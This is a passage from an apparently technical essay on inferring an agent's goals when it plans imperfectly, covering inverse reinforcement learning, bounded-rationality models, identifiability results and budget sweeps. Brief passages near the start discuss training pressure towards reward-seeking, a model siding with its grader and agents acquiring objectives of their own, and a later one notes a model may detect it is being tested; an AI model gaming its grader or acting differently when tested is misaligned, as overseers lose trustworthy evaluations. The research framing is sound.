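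The two are level at 100 kinds of task. If the model initially tried the general strategy half as often, they would be level at 200. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts very rare. Both calculations are arguments about the direction of the pressure. The count also leaves out that a strategy becomes more frequent as training reinforces it, which would widen an early lead.

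Hubinger and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that variety favours agents that search for plans. Let P be the total effort available in training, N the number of different situations, and f(x) the effort needed to produce an agent whose own search contributes x in each situation. The effort applied to each situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose the training budget P is 1,000, and producing an agent whose search contributes 5 in each situation uses 100 of that budget. With 10 situations, an agent without search gets 100 per situation and an agent with search gets 95. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 and 14, so the agent with search does better. By this argument, spreading a fixed training budget over more situations makes an agent more likely to have an objective of its own, while a penalty on running time makes this less likely.

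The o3 results cannot test the prediction about variety, because the four versions differ in how much training they had. A test would need at least two training runs with equal computation but different numbers of tasks, followed by the same measurement of how far each model sides with its grader.

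## Inferring goals from agents that plan imperfectly

Højmark and colleagues could test which party o3 followed because they could retrain it on invented documents. An observer who can only watch an agent has to work backwards from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward that would explain what the agent did. In the Bayesian version, the observer starts with a prior, P(g), which is how likely each goal g seems before the agent has done anything. A model of the agent then gives the probability that an agent with goal g would take each action, and the observer multiplies these together:

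P(g | a_1, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) · P(a_1 | s_1, g) · … · P(a_T | s_T, g)

Here a_t is the action the agent took in state s_t, and ∝ means the observer rescales the results to add up to 1.

The inferred goal depends heavily on the model of the agent. In the corridor example, one exit is two steps to the agent's left and the other is six steps to its right. Two goals are equally likely before the agent moves. Either the left exit is worth 10 to the agent and the right exit 4, or the reverse. The agent then goes left.

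An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5 expects the agent to choose its better exit 95% of the time, because the exits differ by 6 points. One left turn therefore makes it 95% likely that the agent prefers the left exit, and a second from the same square raises this to 99.8%. Another observer believes that half of all agents look only five steps ahead and the other half search the whole corridor. On that view, every agent that prefers the left exit goes left, but so do half of those that prefer the right, so one left turn makes it only two-thirds likely that the agent prefers the left exit. A hundred more left turns from the same square would not change this, because the short-sighted agents would turn left every time.

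The agent now starts in the middle, four steps from each exit, and goes right. Choosing the wrong exit still loses it 6 points, so in the Boltzmann model this turn exactly cancels the evidence from one left turn. After one left turn and one right turn, the first observer is back at 50%. The second observer is certain that the agent prefers the right exit, because both kinds of agent can see both exits from the middle.

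Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, criticize the Boltzmann model for making the chance of a mistake depend on how much the mistake loses, and not on how hard the better action was to find. The model therefore can't explain an agent that, with the same amount at stake, chooses well when the search is easy and badly when it is hard.

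The second observer still needed a correct idea of how agents fall short. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and generality in choosing one. Assuming people are perfectly rational yields a prediction for any situation, but the assumption is false. A list of known biases is more accurate in the situations where psychologists found them, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new one. Ho and Griffiths hope that resource rationality can offer both, because it derives people's mistakes from their limits.

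### Inferring the budget along with the goal

Jacob and colleagues' own proposal is the latent inference budget model, in which the observer infers an agent's budget together with its goal. ("Latent" means that the observer never sees the budget directly.) The probability that agent i takes action a in state s is an average over possible budgets b:

P(a | s) = Σ_b p(b | η_i) · π(a | s; R, b)

The last term is the probability that an agent with reward R takes the action after planning with budget b. The term p(b | η_i) is the probability that agent i plans with that budget, and η_i stands for the parameters of this distribution. Agents can share one R, as chess players all aim to win, while each has its own η_i. The researchers fit R and all the η_i to the observed actions.

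Jacob and colleagues compute the sum without planning separately for every budget. They model agents with anytime algorithms, which can return an answer at every step, usually a better one the longer they run. A 20-step search produces the answers it would have given after 1 step, 2 steps and so on, so one run covers all 20 budgets. Separate runs would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps.

They first tried the model on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The model recovered these budgets almost perfectly, and it predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new states, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's β did not differ significantly between the agents, so it did not reflect how much further ahead some of them planned.

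These were ideal conditions, because Jacob and colleagues generated the data with the same kind of agent that their model assumes. Much of the 24-point gap also came from the poor performance of the Boltzmann model, which did worse than a random guess among the four directions. Even 44% is not high for a model with the right form and nearly the right budgets. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred exit rewards, although some errors were unavoidable because the simulated agents chose partly at random. If the rewards were the problem, the model inferred the agents' budgets nearly correctly but their goals partly incorrectly.

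The next test used records of people playing a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener tries to pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would interpret or choose words. According to the fitted model, speakers in the least successful pairs described colours literally, while speakers in better pairs sometimes anticipated the listener. These estimates show how the players differed, but they hardly helped to identify which colour the speaker meant. With players grouped by skill, the model was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. With games grouped by difficulty, it was slightly worse than the Boltzmann version, at 82.7% compared with 83.5%. The speaker's intended colour is the closest thing to an unknown goal in the human data, so this result is a reason for less optimism than the maze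 results suggested.

In the last test, the model predicted people's chess moves, using about 75,000 moves from players whose ratings and time limits were known. The budget was the number of positions that a tree search examines before choosing a move. With players grouped by rating, the model predicted 44.17% of moves. An alternative model that varied how widely the search explores, rather than how long it runs, predicted 43.77%, and a network that imitated human moves without any search predicted 42.06%.

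The inferred chess budgets are more interesting than the small gain in accuracy because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time on the clock. Jacob and colleagues fitted a separate budget distribution for each type of time limit, and the model did not require longer games to have larger budgets. This is the kind of independent check that Lieder and Griffiths asked for. But Jacob and colleagues did not infer the players' goals. They assumed that every player wanted to win, and they had already trained the network that estimates each position's value.

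### Agents that plan a little, act and replan

People often plan part of the way, act, and then plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that do this. The agent draws a random budget for how many states to explore, then carries out a partial plan towards a promising state it found. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again. Medium budgets are the most common, since very long plans take a lot of effort and very short ones help little.

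One of their puzzles has three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that plans too briefly may use its only key on the way to the blue gem and then come to a second locked door. It can no longer reach the blue gem, but its behaviour still shows that it wanted that gem.

Sequential inverse plan search keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every step the agent takes, the method gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the step. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the plan no longer covers what the agent does next. The observer therefore doesn't have to solve the entire puzzle for every possible goal in advance, which the usual Boltzmann approach requires.

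Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method with two Boltzmann observers. The first had to compute good actions across the whole puzzle. It mostly failed to finish, and in the gem puzzle it did no better than chance. The second had a large advantage because it was given in advance the states the agent would visit and could concentrate on those. The table shows how often plan search and the second observer ranked the true goal first.

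| Puzzle (number of possible goals) | Plan search, a quarter of the way through | Boltzmann, a quarter of the way through | Plan search, three quarters | Boltzmann, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

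Plan search was better early in three of the four puzzles, but the Boltzmann observer was ahead in all four by the later point. So a Boltzmann model can often identify the goal, given enough behaviour and someone to do the planning for it. A large part of plan search's advantage is that it doesn't need the planning done for it. As in the maze study, the test data favoured the new method, because the imperfect agents followed the planning model it assumes. Plan search also worked on routes that five people produced. Three quarters of the way through a route, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% in the block puzzle.

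Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to guess the agent's goal while watching it in the gem puzzle. Plan search's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with these guesses, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer's. When an agent walked back to fetch a key it had missed, for example, people and plan search both inferred that its goal was the gem behind the second door. The Boltzmann observer still rated a different gem more likely, because random errors can also make an agent undo its earlier steps. Eight people is a very small sample, but a follow-up with more people found similar agreement.

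### Mistaken goals and mistaken actions

That follow-up, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), added two kinds of mistake to the planning model. An agent can do something it didn't intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. It can also temporarily pursue a garbled version of its goal, like someone who means to spell "cower" with lettered blocks but starts stacking "cwoer".

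In one gem puzzle, the agent needed two more keys to reach the red gem but used the key it had on the first door. As soon as the door opened, the 18 people in the analysis recognised that the agent wanted the red gem, although they knew it could no longer reach it. At that moment, the Boltzmann model assigned a lower probability to the red gem and a higher one to the yellow gem, the only gem the agent could reach without a key. An observer using this model would therefore have taken the agent's mistake as evidence that it had wanted a different gem.

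The full model's correlation with human guesses was 0.88 in the gem puzzle and 0.89 in the block puzzle, higher than for any of the simpler models. However, when an agent in the gem puzzle took only a few false steps, models whose only mistakes were random actions fitted slightly better. The Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans in the block puzzle, probably because the agents recovered from them within one or two moves. Random noise seems to approximate bad planning adequately when the bad plan's effects are brief. The overall comparison also somewhat favors the full model, because Alanqary and colleagues adjusted every model's settings separately for each sequence of moves, and the full model had more settings to adjust.

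A high correlation with human guesses does not mean that the guesses are right. People are good at recognising mistakes they might make themselves, such as forgetting a key, but they may be much worse at interpreting a trained network whose limits differ from theirs.

The observer's own limits can also lead to the wrong goal being inferred. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), 100 people watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed which English word of three to eight letters was being spelled. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 words were possible. The paper's model considers only a few words at a time. It proposes words based on the letters already stacked and drops those that would make the earlier moves senseless. Its guesses overlapped with people's slightly more (0.33 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match) than those of an exact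 calculation over every possible word (0.31). In one sequence with misleading first moves, both the people and the model kept guessing "atom" and "custom" after later moves had counted against them. An observer with more computation would have dropped those words sooner from the same moves.

### False beliefs and temptation

Some systematic mistakes come from false beliefs or hyperbolic discounting of the future rather than from too little planning. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers agents' preferences while allowing for both. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 to the agent, while $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so an agent that plans to wait for the larger sum will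 take the $100 instead when day 30 arrives.

In the researchers' main example, an agent sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. They call this agent naive because it didn't foresee the temptation. A sophisticated agent would foresee it and take a longer route that avoids the shop.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and once takes the long way round to eat at a cafe. A model with hyperbolic discounting gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. Without hyperbolic discounting, the model pointed to doughnuts as the preference and treated the cafe visit as noise. When 50 people saw the same three episodes, 54% (±7 points) said that the agent preferred the cafe. Both figures are close to 50%. Even so, the long route can offset two visits to the doughnut shop, because it makes little sense unless the agent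 was avoiding something.

A false belief could also explain the long route. The agent might have gone to a noodle shop along the way, not knowing it had closed, and then settled for the cafe. People who knew nothing about the agent's past choices or knowledge attributed its routes to false beliefs or simple preferences more often than to temptation.

Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value of each meal as the agent's preference, so an agent can prefer the cafe and still choose doughnuts. This is a reasonable description of someone who regrets the doughnuts. But at the door of the shop, the agent's decision process selects for doughnuts, and more time to plan there would not necessarily change that. Whether the cafe or the doughnut is its real goal depends partly on whether "goal" means the option with the higher undiscounted value or the one its decision process selects for.

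### What hesitation reveals

How long an agent takes to choose is further evidence about its goal. In the drift-diffusion model, a stronger preference leads to a faster choice, so an observer can use the model to infer the strength of a preference from the time taken. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people reason this way. Participants watched videos of someone choosing between two hidden items after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. For each extra second, the 415 viewers in the analysis rated the chooser's preference about 2.9 points weaker on a 50-point scale.

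In a second experiment, the chooser took item A over B after 3 seconds and A over C after 9 seconds. These choices alone don't show whether the chooser prefers B or C. But the 478 viewers leaned towards C by 8 points out of 50, presumably because they took the longer hesitation to mean that C was closer to A in value. They leaned by 22 to 25 points when the choices alone showed which item the chooser preferred, so they treated timing as weaker evidence than choices.

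A fast choice can also mean that the chooser took little care. With σ = 1, an agent with a drift of 1 and boundaries at ±2 decides in 1.9 units of time on average, and so does an agent with a drift of 0.1 and boundaries at ±1.4. The first agent's preference is ten times as strong, but an observer can't tell the two apart from a single response time. The observer could distinguish them over repeated choices, because the first agent takes its preferred option 98% of the time and the second only 57%. Gates and colleagues found that when viewers knew whether a chooser was cautious or careless, they took it into account. An observer who doesn't know that an agent faced a deadline may likewise mistake a rushed choice for a strong preference.

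People infer preferences much less accurately from response times than from choices. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024), 46 observers estimated how generous 16 other people were from their decisions about dividing points. The observers' final estimates correlated with the truth at 0.84 when they saw only the choices and at 0.41 when they saw only the response times. Seeing both was no better than seeing only the choices. The response times contained more information than the observers used, since a drift-diffusion model fitted to the times alone gave estimates that correlated at 0.83 with estimates from the choices.

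### When response times can settle a preference

An observer cannot always tell from choices alone which option an agent values more, even after seeing thousands of them. Suppose option x seems better to an agent by 1 point on 60% of days, and option y seems better by 3 points on the other 40%. The agent chooses x more often, but on average it values y more, by 0.6 points. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that the day-to-day variation is symmetrical, which they can't check from the choices.

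Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, showed that response times can replace this assumption. They assume only that a larger difference in value at the moment of choice makes the choice faster. Let p be the share of choices that go to x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that the agent has made by time t. The agent must value x at least as much as y on average if, at every t,

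F_y(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_x(t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the condition easier to read. If we time each trial from its start, then at every moment the agent must have chosen x in at least as many trials as y. In the example, suppose a 3-point difference takes 1 second and a 1-point difference takes 3 seconds. After 1 second, the agent has chosen y in 40 of 100 trials and x in none, so the condition fails and the observer should not conclude that the agent prefers x. If the y choices had been the slow ones, the condition would have held.

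If the variation is symmetrical, response times can also rank two options that the agent has never had to choose between. Suppose the agent usually chooses z over x and z over y. If it takes longer to choose z over x than z over y, then x is closer to z in value, so the agent prefers x to y. Gates and colleagues' viewers made the same inference about B and C. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that the comparison should use a particular percentile of the response times rather than their average. For a pair in which the agent chooses z with probability p, this is the time by which it has made a share (1 − p)/p of its choices of z. If it chooses z 80% of the time, for example, this is the time by which it has made the fastest quarter of those choices.

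These results depend on agents choosing faster when their preferences are stronger, and a starting bias can break that link. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, the hurried agent started close to the boundary for the option it liked less and chose that option 71% of the time. It also chose that option faster than the other one, so its decision times would strongly suggest the wrong preference. Decision times are useless for inferring the preferences of a program that always searches to the same depth, because its time per move depends on how many positions it examines and not on how much better one move is.

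### Applying these models to AI agents

Most of the evidence above comes from people and simple simulated agents. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) fitted timing models to current AI systems as well as to 150 people. Each person or AI system played a card game with a program whose strategy was known. The two players had to put down all their cards in ascending order without communicating, so a long silence suggested that the partner's lowest card was high. The researchers worked out which of six strategies best described each person or AI system.

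The larger language models, and people paired with the more complex partners, mostly behaved like a Bayesian player, which updates its estimate of the partner's lowest card as the silence continues and plays once it is confident enough that its own card is lower. But people also learned from their particular partner. With one type of partner, people's error rate fell from 18.8% early in the game to 12.6% late, while GPT-6's hardly changed, from 9.5% to 9.4%.

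The experimenter repeatedly asked the language models that played through text whether to wait or play, and changing how much game time passed between prompts could change how long they waited. The models seemed to respond partly to the number of prompts and not just to the time, although larger models did this less. An observer who treated their delays as hesitation could therefore be measuring how often the experimenter had prompted them. The players in the study also had no uncertainty about each other's goals, since both wanted to put the cards down in order and only the partner's cards were hidden.

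Experimenters can often set a trained agent's budget instead of inferring it, but predicting how the agent would act under each candidate goal is harder. Jacob and colleagues could do this in the mazes because they had written the search procedure and could run it with any rewards. An observer doesn't have a version of a trained network for each goal it might have, so they would have to substitute some standard search and assume that it fails in the same ways. That could be a poor assumption for the Sokoban network, in which Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of the value of each plan. If the network and the substitute make different mistakes, the observer may again explain a planning failure by attributing to the network a goal it doesn't have.

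## Telling a limited agent from one with a different goal

An observer who assumes the wrong planning procedure can infer the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation alone can reveal both the procedure and the goal. Even an observer who knows exactly what the agent does in every situation and prefers simple explanations can't infer its goal without assuming something about how it plans.

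### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward R, which gives a value to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. The pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. The planner includes all the agent's biases and limits, including its budget.

Take an agent in the corridor, with an exit worth 4 two steps to its left and an exit worth 10 six steps to its right. It looks four steps ahead and goes left. Each of these pairs predicts that:

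| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Looks four steps ahead | 4 at the left exit, 10 at the right |
| Perfect | 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Perverse (picks the worst action) | −1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent (follows π whatever the reward) | 0 for everything |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the perfect, perverse and indifferent pairs degenerate. These pairs fit any policy, so watching the agent in more corridors cannot rule them out. A planner that looks four steps ahead for the worst outcome, paired with exits worth −4 and −10, also produces the same behavior as the true pair.

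When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward turns a program for the true pair into one that produces the agent's behaviour. A few more lines, such as "reward whatever this program does", turn that into a program for a degenerate pair. If the true pair takes 10,000 characters and the additions take 200, some degenerate pair takes at most 10,200, and possibly far fewer. The same reasoning applies to every pair that fits, so some degenerate pair is always about as short as the shortest explanation.

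They also argue, without a proof, that the pair people would find reasonable for a human being is much longer than the shortest pair. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker for simple machines, because a four-step search and two exit values make a very short program, which may well be the shortest of all. But it would be so little shorter than the degenerate pairs that a different programming language could change which is shortest.

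Penalising explanations that are slow to run would do little to rule out these planners. The perfect planner in the table checks the reward of every action, so in a chess position with 30 legal moves it would run the whole policy 30 times. But one standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so a thirtyfold slowdown adds only about 5 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a planner that recognises a reward of this form and runs the policy just once. The indifferent planner needs no extra time.

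### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge each other's goals constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. Goal inference is therefore still possible despite the result, but anyone who infers a goal should be able to name the assumption the inference depends on.

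One option is to look inside the agent. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. We could tell which one she has from her decision procedure if we knew what its internal variables stood for. Letting Alice see Bob's cards before she chose would also help, because it would remove the uncertainty that makes the two goals look alike.

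Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from data how an agent plans. They simulated 12 kinds of agent on 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly, while others had a bias, such as seeing only nearby rewards. A neural network learned to imitate an agent's planning, and the researchers then worked backwards through the network to infer the reward.

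To get around the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. They also needed either 7,000 examples with known rewards or a starting assumption that the agent plans almost perfectly. They scored each inferred reward by the share of the maximum true reward that someone would earn by pursuing it. Learning the planner scored 90% on average with the known rewards and 86% with the near-perfect assumption. Treating every agent as a Boltzmann chooser scored 80%, and treating every agent as perfect scored 67%. Without known rewards, the method depended almost entirely on the near-perfect assumption, and its score fell to 3% when they removed it.

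The results for the short-sighted agent are less encouraging. Learning its planner scored 81% or 83%, depending on the method, and assuming that it planned perfectly also scored 83%. Learning did help when the short-sighted agent also chose partly at random. The network was part of the problem, since for an agent that did plan perfectly, the learned planning models scored about 87%, compared with 98% for an exact one. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from imprecise planning outweighed the gain from flexibility, and that better networks might change this.

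### Which modelling errors ruin the inference

No model of an agent is exactly right, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) derives this tolerance for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. If the agent tries every action occasionally and always takes the best action most often, an observer using the Boltzmann model will infer a reward under which the same actions are best, even if the agent's errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. The observer can also have the wrong β and still rank all possible policies correctly. Inference that assumes the agent always chooses perfectly does not tolerate such errors.

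The corridor agent fails the Boltzmann condition. From its starting square, it most often goes left, which is not the best action for its reward, so the guarantee does not apply. The same is true of the chess program that always takes the defended pawn.

Under every standard model, even a small error in the discount factor can produce an inferred reward far from the true one. Skalse and Abate proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which is about the distance of a reward picked at random. In their 2022 paper, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

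In their example, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a halfway point. Suppose it gains 900 for reaching the halfway point and loses 1,000 on the next step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later loss counts for 900 and cancels the gain. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 therefore cannot tell whether the gain and loss are part of the agent's reward. But at γ = 0.89 the loss counts for only 890, so together they add 10 to the value of stopping, which may be enough to change the agent's route.

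Errors about how the world works cause similar problems. On a slippery floor, a step to the right might be equally likely to go straight, drift up or drift down. A reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each drift then averages 1 per step, the same as a reward of 1 for every rightward move. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first reward penalises going right and the second favours it. Overlooking an agent's short planning horizon resembles these errors. An agent that looks four steps ahead chooses as if the world ended after four steps, so an observer who assumes a full search is wrong about the world the agent is planning for.

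These theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, and payments of 900 and −1,000 that happen to cancel are unlikely in practice. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. In the corridor, suppose we know that only the exits carry a reward and that the agent searches the whole corridor with γ = 0.75. A left turn then implies that the right exit is worth less than 1/0.75⁴ = 3.16 times as much as the left. An observer who assumed 0.74 would put the limit at 3.33, so with this restriction a small error in the model leads to a small error in the goal. An observer who assumed 0.9 would put the limit at 1.52 and wrongly exclude the true ratio of 2.5.

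*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews earlier simulations with many human-like biases. These confirmed that a wrong model of the agent can cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the model improved. A bias can even help an observer who understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent can try for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational agent stays away whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from its choice, whereas an overoptimistic agent shows which reward is larger by heading for it.

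### What a budget sweep adds

A budget sweep runs the same agent on the same task at several budgets and compares its choices. The experimenter sets the budgets, whereas Jacob and colleagues had to infer those of the people they studied. For example, the corridor agent might go left when it can look two to five steps ahead and right when it can look six or more.

Even this pattern does not identify the goal on its own. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies again if we treat the budget as one more feature of the situation. A perfect planner would make the same choices if its reward favoured the left exit on small budgets and the right exit on large ones.

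A sweep over budgets becomes informative if we assume that the goal stays fixed. Apart from ties, a perfect planner with one fixed reward would choose the same exit at every budget, so the agent's switch from left to right at six steps rules out that explanation. The switch doesn't rule out the perverse planner, because a search for the worst outcome with exits worth −4 and −10 would switch in the same way. It also doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which can follow any pattern.

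To exclude the perverse and indifferent agents, we need to know roughly what kind of planner the agent has. It may be enough to assume that more computation usually helps the agent by its own standard. The perverse agent does worse by its own standard when it searches further, ending up with −10 instead of −4. The indifferent agent has nothing to gain. The short-sighted agent with exits worth 4 and 10 gains 6, as the assumption requires. This assumption is much weaker than the one that usually misleads observers, which is that the agent chooses well at any particular budget.

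Both assumptions can fail. Changing the budget may also change how the agent interprets its situation. Pardo and colleagues' one-legged robot threw itself forward as its time ran out because it could observe the clock, and a language model given an unusual budget may detect that it is in a test. More computation does not always help, either. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, planners with inaccurate models did worse when they planned further ahead.

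Researchers can partly check a sweep's assumptions by testing their predictions. If the exits are worth 4 and 10 to the agent, a four-step search with those values should predict what the agent does in new corridors when it has only four steps. For instance, the agent should go right when both exits are four steps away. An explanation in which the goal changed with the budget would not predict this unless someone added it afterwards.

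### Separating five explanations of a left turn

The corridor agent's left turn could come from at least five kinds of agent:

- **Short planning:** it values the exits at 4 and 10 but looks only four steps ahead.
- **Discounting:** it searches the whole corridor with a discount factor of 0.75, which makes the left exit worth 2.25 and the right exit 1.78.
- **A learned cost of thinking:** it could search further but subtracts 2 for each extra step it looks ahead. It expects four more steps to gain it 6, which is less than the 8 it would subtract.
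- **A different goal:** it adds a bonus of 8 to the left exit, so it values the exits at 12 and 10.
- **Random error:** it follows the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1 and picks the left exit 35% of the time.

As before, raising the reward at the right exit from 10 to 100 makes the discounting agent go right, because that exit is then worth 17.8 to it. The short-sighted agent's choice doesn't change. If the reward stays at 10 but each agent can search six steps ahead, the short-sighted agent goes right, while the discounting agent, which already saw both exits, still goes left.

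The experimenter could make planning easier, without changing the rewards or the delay, by installing a conveyor belt that carries the agent to the right exit. The trip still takes six steps, but the agent has only one decision to make. As a hint, the experimenter could show the agent the full route to the right exit and let it compare that route with its own plan. The table shows what to expect from each change on its own.

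| Explanation | More budget | Right exit raised to 100 | Conveyor belt | Hint of the route | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short planning | switches to right | stays left | switches to right | switches to right | same choice |
| Discounting | stays left | switches to right | stays left | stays left | same choice |
| Learned cost of thinking | stays left | switches if it knows about the increase before it searches | switches to right | switches to right | same choice |
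| Different goal | stays left | switches if the goal also counts the points | stays left | stays left | same choice |
| Random error | little change | almost always right | little change | little change | choices vary |

The easiest test is to run the agent repeatedly. An agent that picks the left exit 35% of the time would pick it ten times in a row in only about one of every 36,000 sets of ten runs. But a limited planner can also be random, for instance if it judges each route from a handful of simulations. Its choices would become more consistent as its budget grew.

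Discounting and a different goal can produce identical rows, so telling them apart takes another test. If the agent starts midway between the exits, discounting no longer favours either one. The discounting agent then goes right, and the agent with the bonus goes left. The test shows whether the agent would still choose the left exit if neither exit took longer to reach. This is useful even if one counts impatience as part of what an agent wants, which would make discounting a kind of different goal.

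An agent can also have two limits at once. Suppose it looks four steps ahead and has a discount factor of 0.75. Extra budget alone doesn't change its choice, because the right exit is worth too little after discounting. Raising the right exit's value to 100 points alone doesn't either, because the agent can't see that far. The belt and the hint don't change its choice either. Tested one change at a time, this agent looks like one that wants the left exit regardless of points. It goes right only when the experimenter raises both the budget and the exit's value, so a careful sweep has to include combinations of changes.

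An agent may also seem to have a different goal because it lacks knowledge. The essay *Goal-directedness* describes an animal that can't tell poisonous berries from sweet ones. If a poisonous berry is worth −100 to it, a sweet one is worth 2, and one plant in 50 is poisonous, the average value of a berry is slightly below zero. So it does best to avoid them all, and an observer might conclude that it dislikes sweet berries. The animal would start eating the sweet berries if someone marked the poisonous plants, but not if it only had more time to think.

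### Testing whether a cost of attention could explain the choices

Economists have a related test that does not require the experimenter to know how much effort attention takes. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, identified every pattern of mistakes an agent could make if it weighs the benefit of learning more against the effort involved. The observer proposes a utility function and records how often the agent chooses each option in each state of the world. The choices must then meet two conditions.

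One condition is that the agent makes the best use of what it has learned. Take the earlier choice between option A, worth 5, and option B, worth 8 or 0 with equal chance. Suppose the agent picks B in 80% of the cases where B is good and 20% of those where it is bad. B is then worth 6.4 on average when the agent picks it, which is more than A. If the agent instead picked B in 60% of the good cases and 40% of the bad ones, B would be worth only 4.8 when picked, and the agent would do better by always taking A. Limited attention, however severe, can't explain that second pattern, because switching to A would need no further information.

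The other condition compares different problems and requires that swapping the agent's attention between them would not raise total utility. Suppose a correct guess earns 1 point in one task and 10 in another, and the tasks are otherwise identical. An agent that is right 90% of the time in the 1-point task and 60% of the time in the 10-point task averages 0.9 + 6 = 6.9 points in total. Swapping its attention would give 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 points using the same total attention, so this agent violates the condition. In their earlier working paper, Caplin and Dean (2014) reported that, in simple cases, people adjusted their attention to the rewards as the theory requires.

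If choices fail the test, the proposed utility cannot explain them with any fixed cost of attention. Passing is weaker evidence, because a utility of zero for every outcome always passes. As with the indifferent planner, no change in the choices could raise that utility. Caplin and Dean also found limits on how precisely choices can reveal the cost of attention.

Failing the economists' test does not show that the agent has a different goal, either. The chess program that looks one move ahead captures every pawn its queen can reach. Capturing an undefended pawn gains 1 point and capturing a defended one loses 8, so always capturing gains material on average only if fewer than one pawn in nine is defended. If more are defended, the program fails the test for the goal of keeping its material, even though its search selects moves for that goal. The test assumes that an agent allows for what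 it hasn't examined, but this program chooses moves as if a recapture it hasn't looked for won't happen. A deeper search would reveal this at once, so the test works best alongside a budget sweep.

### When the ranking depends on the time allowed

Sweeps also matter when comparing agents with each other. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, which compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The longer runs are evidence against two explanations that the two-hour results alone could not rule out, that the experts were less able or that they were hardly trying.

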